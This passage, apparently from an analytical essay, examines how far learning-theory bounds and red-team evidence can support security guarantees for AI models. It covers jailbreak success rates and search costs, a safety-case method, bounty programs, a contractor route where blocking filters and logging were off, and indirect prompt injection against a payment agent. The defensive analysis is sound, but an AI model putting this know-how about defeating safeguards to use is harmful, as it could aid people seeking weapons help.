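If any of these is false, the theorem is still true but doesn't apply to the system.

### Copied prompts and accidental shifts

Copying breaks smoothness because when many people submit the same working prompt, σ soon becomes so small that the bound p/σ exceeds 1. An operator can block a prompt that keeps appearing. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) expected developers to have blocked public jailbreaks this way, so they adapted the jailbreaks instead of copying them.

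But a method can still work after its exact wording has stopped working. Timm and colleagues combined 67 known techniques, either at random or as chosen by experts, and tested the combinations on four leading models. They called a combination a universal jailbreak if it worked more than 75% of the time in at least one dangerous field. Against Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of 1,000 random combinations met this standard, compared with 231 of 500 expert ones. The experts were about 26 times as likely to pick a combination that met it, so their σ relative to random choice was at most about 0.04. Relative to ordinary traffic, where such prompts hardly occur, σ would be far smaller. The experts didn't tailor their choices to any one model, and the study excluded attacks that adapt to a model's responses.

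Smoothness is more plausible when nobody is trying to make the system fail. Suppose questions about deadlines make up 2% of a tax assistant's traffic in most months and 40% in April. If the questions are otherwise the same, no set of inputs becomes more than 20 times as likely, so σ is 0.05 and the failure rate is at most 20 times the measured rate. The model also fits a user who has the assistant answer an ordinary question 20 times and publishes the worst answer. But if a new tax law prompts questions that the test distribution didn't contain, no positive σ describes the change.

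### Bounding the limit in advance

Records of past attacks can show that σ is small, but they can't establish a safe value for it. In the setting of *Characterizing Online and Private Learnability under Distributional Constraints via Generalized Smoothness*, the learner sees only one input drawn from each distribution the adversary chooses. Even if an attacker never changes distribution, a small σ can go undetected. Suppose this attacker sends a particular prompt 0.1% of the time, and the prompt makes up a billionth of ordinary traffic. Then σ is at most one in a million, but a log of 1,000 attacks has a 37% chance of not containing the prompt.

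An operator can sometimes enforce a limit instead of estimating it. If the tax assistant allows only 20 answers per question, the user can choose the worst of at most 20. For an ordinary question with a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per answer, the probability of any failure is then at most 2 × 10⁻⁵. However, the cap requires some control over accounts, since a person with 50 accounts gets 1,000 answers. A defender can also enforce a limit by adding noise.

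The main evidence about an attacker's budget comes from red teams, people an operator pays to attack its system. If a red team succeeds in seven hours, the fastest attack takes seven hours or less. But a guarantee requires a minimum time that every attack takes. Only failed attempts are evidence for a minimum, and they cover only the methods the team tried.

Timm and colleagues estimated that finding a universal jailbreak by random search cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. None of the 1,000 random combinations worked, so if the sample was uniform, the share that works is probably below 0.3%. But there are more than 100 million possible combinations, so up to 300,000 could still work. None of the 500 expert combinations worked either, which is stronger evidence, but it doesn't cover attacks that adapt.

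A long, unsuccessful search can also mislead people about how long the next one will take. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), an analysis from a Washington think tank, reports a January 2026 result in which testers spent more than 1,700 hours on an Anthropic defense without finding a universal jailbreak. In April, the UK AI Security Institute found one for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. The models and testers were different, so the two figures don't measure a trend, but they show that an estimate from one model and one team may not apply to another.

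The time needed to get harmful help also depends on the type of harm. Davies (2025), a researcher at the UK institute, reported in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that getting help with biological misuse took five hours, compared with ten minutes for other harmful content.

### Early mistakes and irreversible harm

A learner with a regret bound of 500 over a million rounds could make all 500 extra mistakes in the first thousand. This may be acceptable if each mistake lets through an unwanted advertisement, but not if one mistake can help someone kill thousands of people. The learner also needs true labels, but an assistant's operator may never find out whether a chemistry answer went to a student or a poisoner.

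Bounds for fixed systems don't need these labels, but they still allow some failures. If the bound on the failure probability is one in a thousand per query, an attacker who sends 1,000 queries may succeed once on average.

One reply is that a catastrophe usually requires more than one failure. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic assumed that people trying to build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons with AI would need dozens of queries over weeks or months. Suppose a project requires 50 harmful answers and the safeguards independently miss each harmful request with 10% probability. The attacker then needs about 500 requests, and the safeguards block about 450 of them, which the operator could notice.

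A universal jailbreak removes this protection because the same method works for all 50 answers. The risk then depends mainly on whether an attacker can find or buy such a jailbreak and keep using it, which neither regret nor the failure rate on ordinary traffic measures.

### When attackers know the defense

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtained the whole system except the key. Security engineers still apply this principle. A defender can replace a stolen key quickly, but it is much harder to redesign a system whose safety depended on nobody understanding it.

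Many of the theorems meet this standard. The bound p/σ holds even if the attacker knows every failing input. The adversarial defense by Gluch and colleagues keeps only some random bits secret.

The estimates that an operator puts into a theorem are more fragile. If attackers don't yet know where a system fails, a σ estimated from their past behavior may be far too high once someone publishes a jailbreak. The effort needed for an attack can also fall, since a technique that took one person months to find may take others minutes to copy. Anthropic's draft severity scale for cybersecurity jailbreaks accounts for this by giving a technique zero for discoverability if it takes months of specialist work to find, and the full score if it is public.

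The effort needed to find a jailbreak has both risen and fallen. Davies reported that the time needed for some models rose from ten minutes to seven hours within six months, although testers eventually broke every system. He attributed the improvement to developers' work on safeguards, because more capable models were only slightly harder to break. CNAS reports that in February 2026 the UK institute developed a more powerful automated attack that needs only a model's responses. An estimate of attack effort can therefore become outdated within months.

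The limits that cryptography assumes on attackers also become outdated, but more predictably. The US encryption standard of 1977, DES, used 56-bit keys. In 1998, the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a key in under three days. Longer keys solve that problem because each additional bit doubles the work of trying every key. Nobody knows a similarly reliable way to increase the work needed to jailbreak an AI system.

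### Worst-case standards in security

Supporters of worst-case models for security claims argue that an attacker needs to find only one weakness and will look for whatever the defender overlooked. A limit based on past attacks reflects attackers who may not have needed to try harder. Research on certified robustness usually follows the worst-case standard, but Garg and colleagues suggest developing certificates against attackers with limited computation, which might give existing methods stronger guarantees.

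Others reply that all practical security depends on attackers' effort being limited. Testers rate safes by how long they resist skilled people with particular tools, and the owner relies on someone responding to the alarm before that time runs out. Anthropic suspects that no developer can currently make a language model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks. If so, a worst-case standard would rule out every assistant with dangerous capabilities, including those that almost nobody could misuse.

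This dispute had practical consequences in June 2026, when researchers at several companies reported a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5. Anthropic described the jailbreak as potentially "narrow" and "non-universal" and did not immediately fix it. The US Commerce Department then barred foreign nationals from using the model, and Anthropic withdrew public access, which has since resumed. CNAS accepts that every model is vulnerable in principle, but argues that developers can make attacks much harder in practice. It recommends that governments judge a jailbreak by how many kinds of request it works on, how long it keeps working in a conversation, what it unlocks and how many people can use it.

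Worst-case guarantees have limits too, since a certificate that covers six changed words doesn't cover seven. Both sides can cite cryptography, which assumes the attacker's effort is limited but allows any strategy. Cryptographers trust signatures because specialists have tried for decades to solve the underlying mathematical problems and failed. Jailbreak tests cover only the strategies that particular testers tried, often for a few hours. The critics are right that such tests don't establish a guarantee against every attacker with a given budget, but cryptography shows that a security claim doesn't have to cover attackers with unlimited resources.

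### A spam filter that keeps learning

Suppose an email provider's filter learns from users, who report spam and recover good messages from the spam folder. Spammers can send thousands of copies of a message whose wording has never appeared in ordinary mail, so smoothness describes them poorly. Clean-label injection fits better because it allows any number of inserted messages with any content. The provider doesn't need to estimate σ or the share of mail that is spam. The filter can abstain by putting a message it is unsure about in a separate folder, which does little harm if the message was spam.

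The guarantee also covers the relevant harm, since one missed advertisement is not a disaster and the filter can learn from it. For a class of VC dimension 10 and a million messages, the earlier bounds allow about 480 mistakes and two abstentions on honest mail if the provider knows the distribution of honest mail. If it doesn't, they allow around 3,200 of each, ignoring constant factors. An average-case test gives no comparable bound when most of the mail could come from attackers.

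Feedback can help spammers get around these bounds, though knowing the algorithm doesn't. The general bound for an unknown distribution assumes that spammers choose their messages in advance, but real spammers can open test accounts and see which messages arrive. A single wrong label can also make the filter discard the best rule, and if users mislabel only 0.5% of a million messages, the filter receives 5,000 wrong labels.

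Algorithms for smooth adversaries tolerate wrong labels, but their regret then counts disagreements with the labels, not true mistakes. The provider would have to assume either that the labels are accurate or that the spammers are smooth. If reliable reviewers check the labels, the injection model is the better choice. It then supports a guarantee stronger than an average-case one, provided some rule in the class fits all the messages. If the labels come from unchecked user reports, neither model clearly supports such a guarantee.

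### An assistant guarded against dangerous requests

A guarantee is harder to give for an assistant that refuses to help with biological weapons. Attackers can copy prompts, and a model that lets them change only a few words doesn't fit, because they write the whole request. The most suitable model limits the time and money an attacker can spend. Developers and researchers have used it in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

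Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer could turn the time a red team needs into an estimate of risk:

1. Experts write a representative set of harmful requests. A red team tries to get the assistant to fulfill them, and the developer records how many it fulfills as time passes.
2. The developer adds the time that attackers would lose when the company bans their accounts.
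3. Experts estimate how many people attempt the harm each year, how long they would persist and how their chance of success grows with time.
4. The developer calculates the expected harm with the assistant and subtracts the harm expected without it.

Suppose an attempt needs 60 answers, which would take 30 days to get without safeguards, and that getting around the safeguards adds 60 days. If half of potential attackers would persist for 30 days but only a tenth would persist for 90, the safeguards reduce the number who get all the answers by four-fifths. If someone publishes a universal jailbreak, the added 60 days may shrink to almost nothing, which would eliminate most of the reduction.

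Clymer and colleagues justify the time estimate by requiring a red team that is more skilled than the expected attackers, has at least the same resources and earns large payments for success. The attackers they consider are novices with less than $30,000. If experts need 60 days, a novice working alone should need at least as long. To deal with novices copying other people's jailbreaks, the developer keeps testing after release, searches the internet and black markets for jailbreaks, and fixes dangerous ones or restricts access within a month. In one simulation, a new universal jailbreak took three months to raise the risk above the acceptable level, so responding within a month was fast enough.

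However, the simulation used example values, and Clymer and colleagues call their risk model a toy with highly uncertain parameters. They also say that this kind of safety case is hard to justify when a few requests could cause great harm. Their budget limit can be compared with later tests reported in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), in which testers found no universal jailbreak for the two strongest models below an estimated cost of $14,000. A novice with almost $30,000 could afford to keep searching, or could switch to a model that costs $58 to break.

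Anthropic has used a similar argument for its own models. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic again assumed that non-experts would need dozens of queries over weeks or months, and judged the risk of catastrophe from known types of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It gave several reasons for thinking that attackers would struggle to get sustained help:

- It had learned of no public universal jailbreak since introducing stronger filters in May 2025.
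- It paid up to $45,000 for a new one, and more than 100 people a month were actively looking.
- Most of the jailbreaks that testers found seemed to make the model's answers worse.

The bounty is a check on the price of an attack. Someone who can find a jailbreak for $10,000 has a good reason to report it and collect the reward, unless a criminal will pay more. Anthropic says that evidence of criminals paying more would undermine the program. It also acknowledges that fixing jailbreaks took longer than it hoped, and that it would be less confident in its safeguards if short conversations gave attackers substantial help.

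The argument turned out to omit a way around the filters. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), about 50,000 people on Anthropic's human-feedback platforms had access without the blocking filters from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off logging of flagged messages. Anthropic later searched the transcripts and found no clearly concerning misuse. In August, it nevertheless raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low", and said similar problems it didn't know about were now more likely.

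No estimate of the time needed for a jailbreak would have covered this route, because the people using it didn't need a jailbreak. For an assistant, the effort model supports a risk estimate for a particular type of attacker over a limited period. That estimate is more informative than an average failure rate, but it isn't a guarantee against attackers in general, and it would be especially weak for harms that require only one successful answer.

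### An agent that accepts only signed instructions

Suppose a company's AI agent can send payments, and software outside the model allows a payment only if an authorized employee has signed the instruction. The company installed the employee's public verification key in that software in advance, so an attacker can't replace it. In the classification scheme of Garg and colleagues, an attacker who writes a whole input can replace the key, because the learner receives only examples and each input has to carry its own key.

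The computational limit fits this case well. It applies to every attacker, including another AI agent, and the company can choose the size of the limit in advance. If the best way to forge a signature is to guess a 128-bit secret, 10²⁰ guesses succeed with a probability of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁹. Publishing the software and the verification key doesn't weaken the guarantee. Large quantum computers could break several common signature schemes, but the company can use schemes designed to resist them.

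An attacker can still copy a signed payment instruction and submit it again, because the signature remains valid. The instruction therefore needs a unique number that the software accepts only once. The company also has to protect the signing key and prevent the agent from changing the software that checks signatures.

With these precautions, the guarantee is that no feasible attacker can authorize a payment without the key. It doesn't cover whether the agent carries out signed instructions correctly. Gluch and colleagues mention indirect prompt injection, in which text in a document or a tool's response diverts an agent from its task. If an employee signs "pay the invoices in this folder", an attacker can put a false invoice there without forging a signature.

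The employee can reduce this risk by signing the recipient and amount of each payment, which the software can check exactly. Specifying more in the signed instruction extends the cryptographic guarantee but makes the agent less useful. If the agent has to decide which invoices are genuine, it relies on the model's judgment, and the signature does not bound how often that judgment will be wrong.
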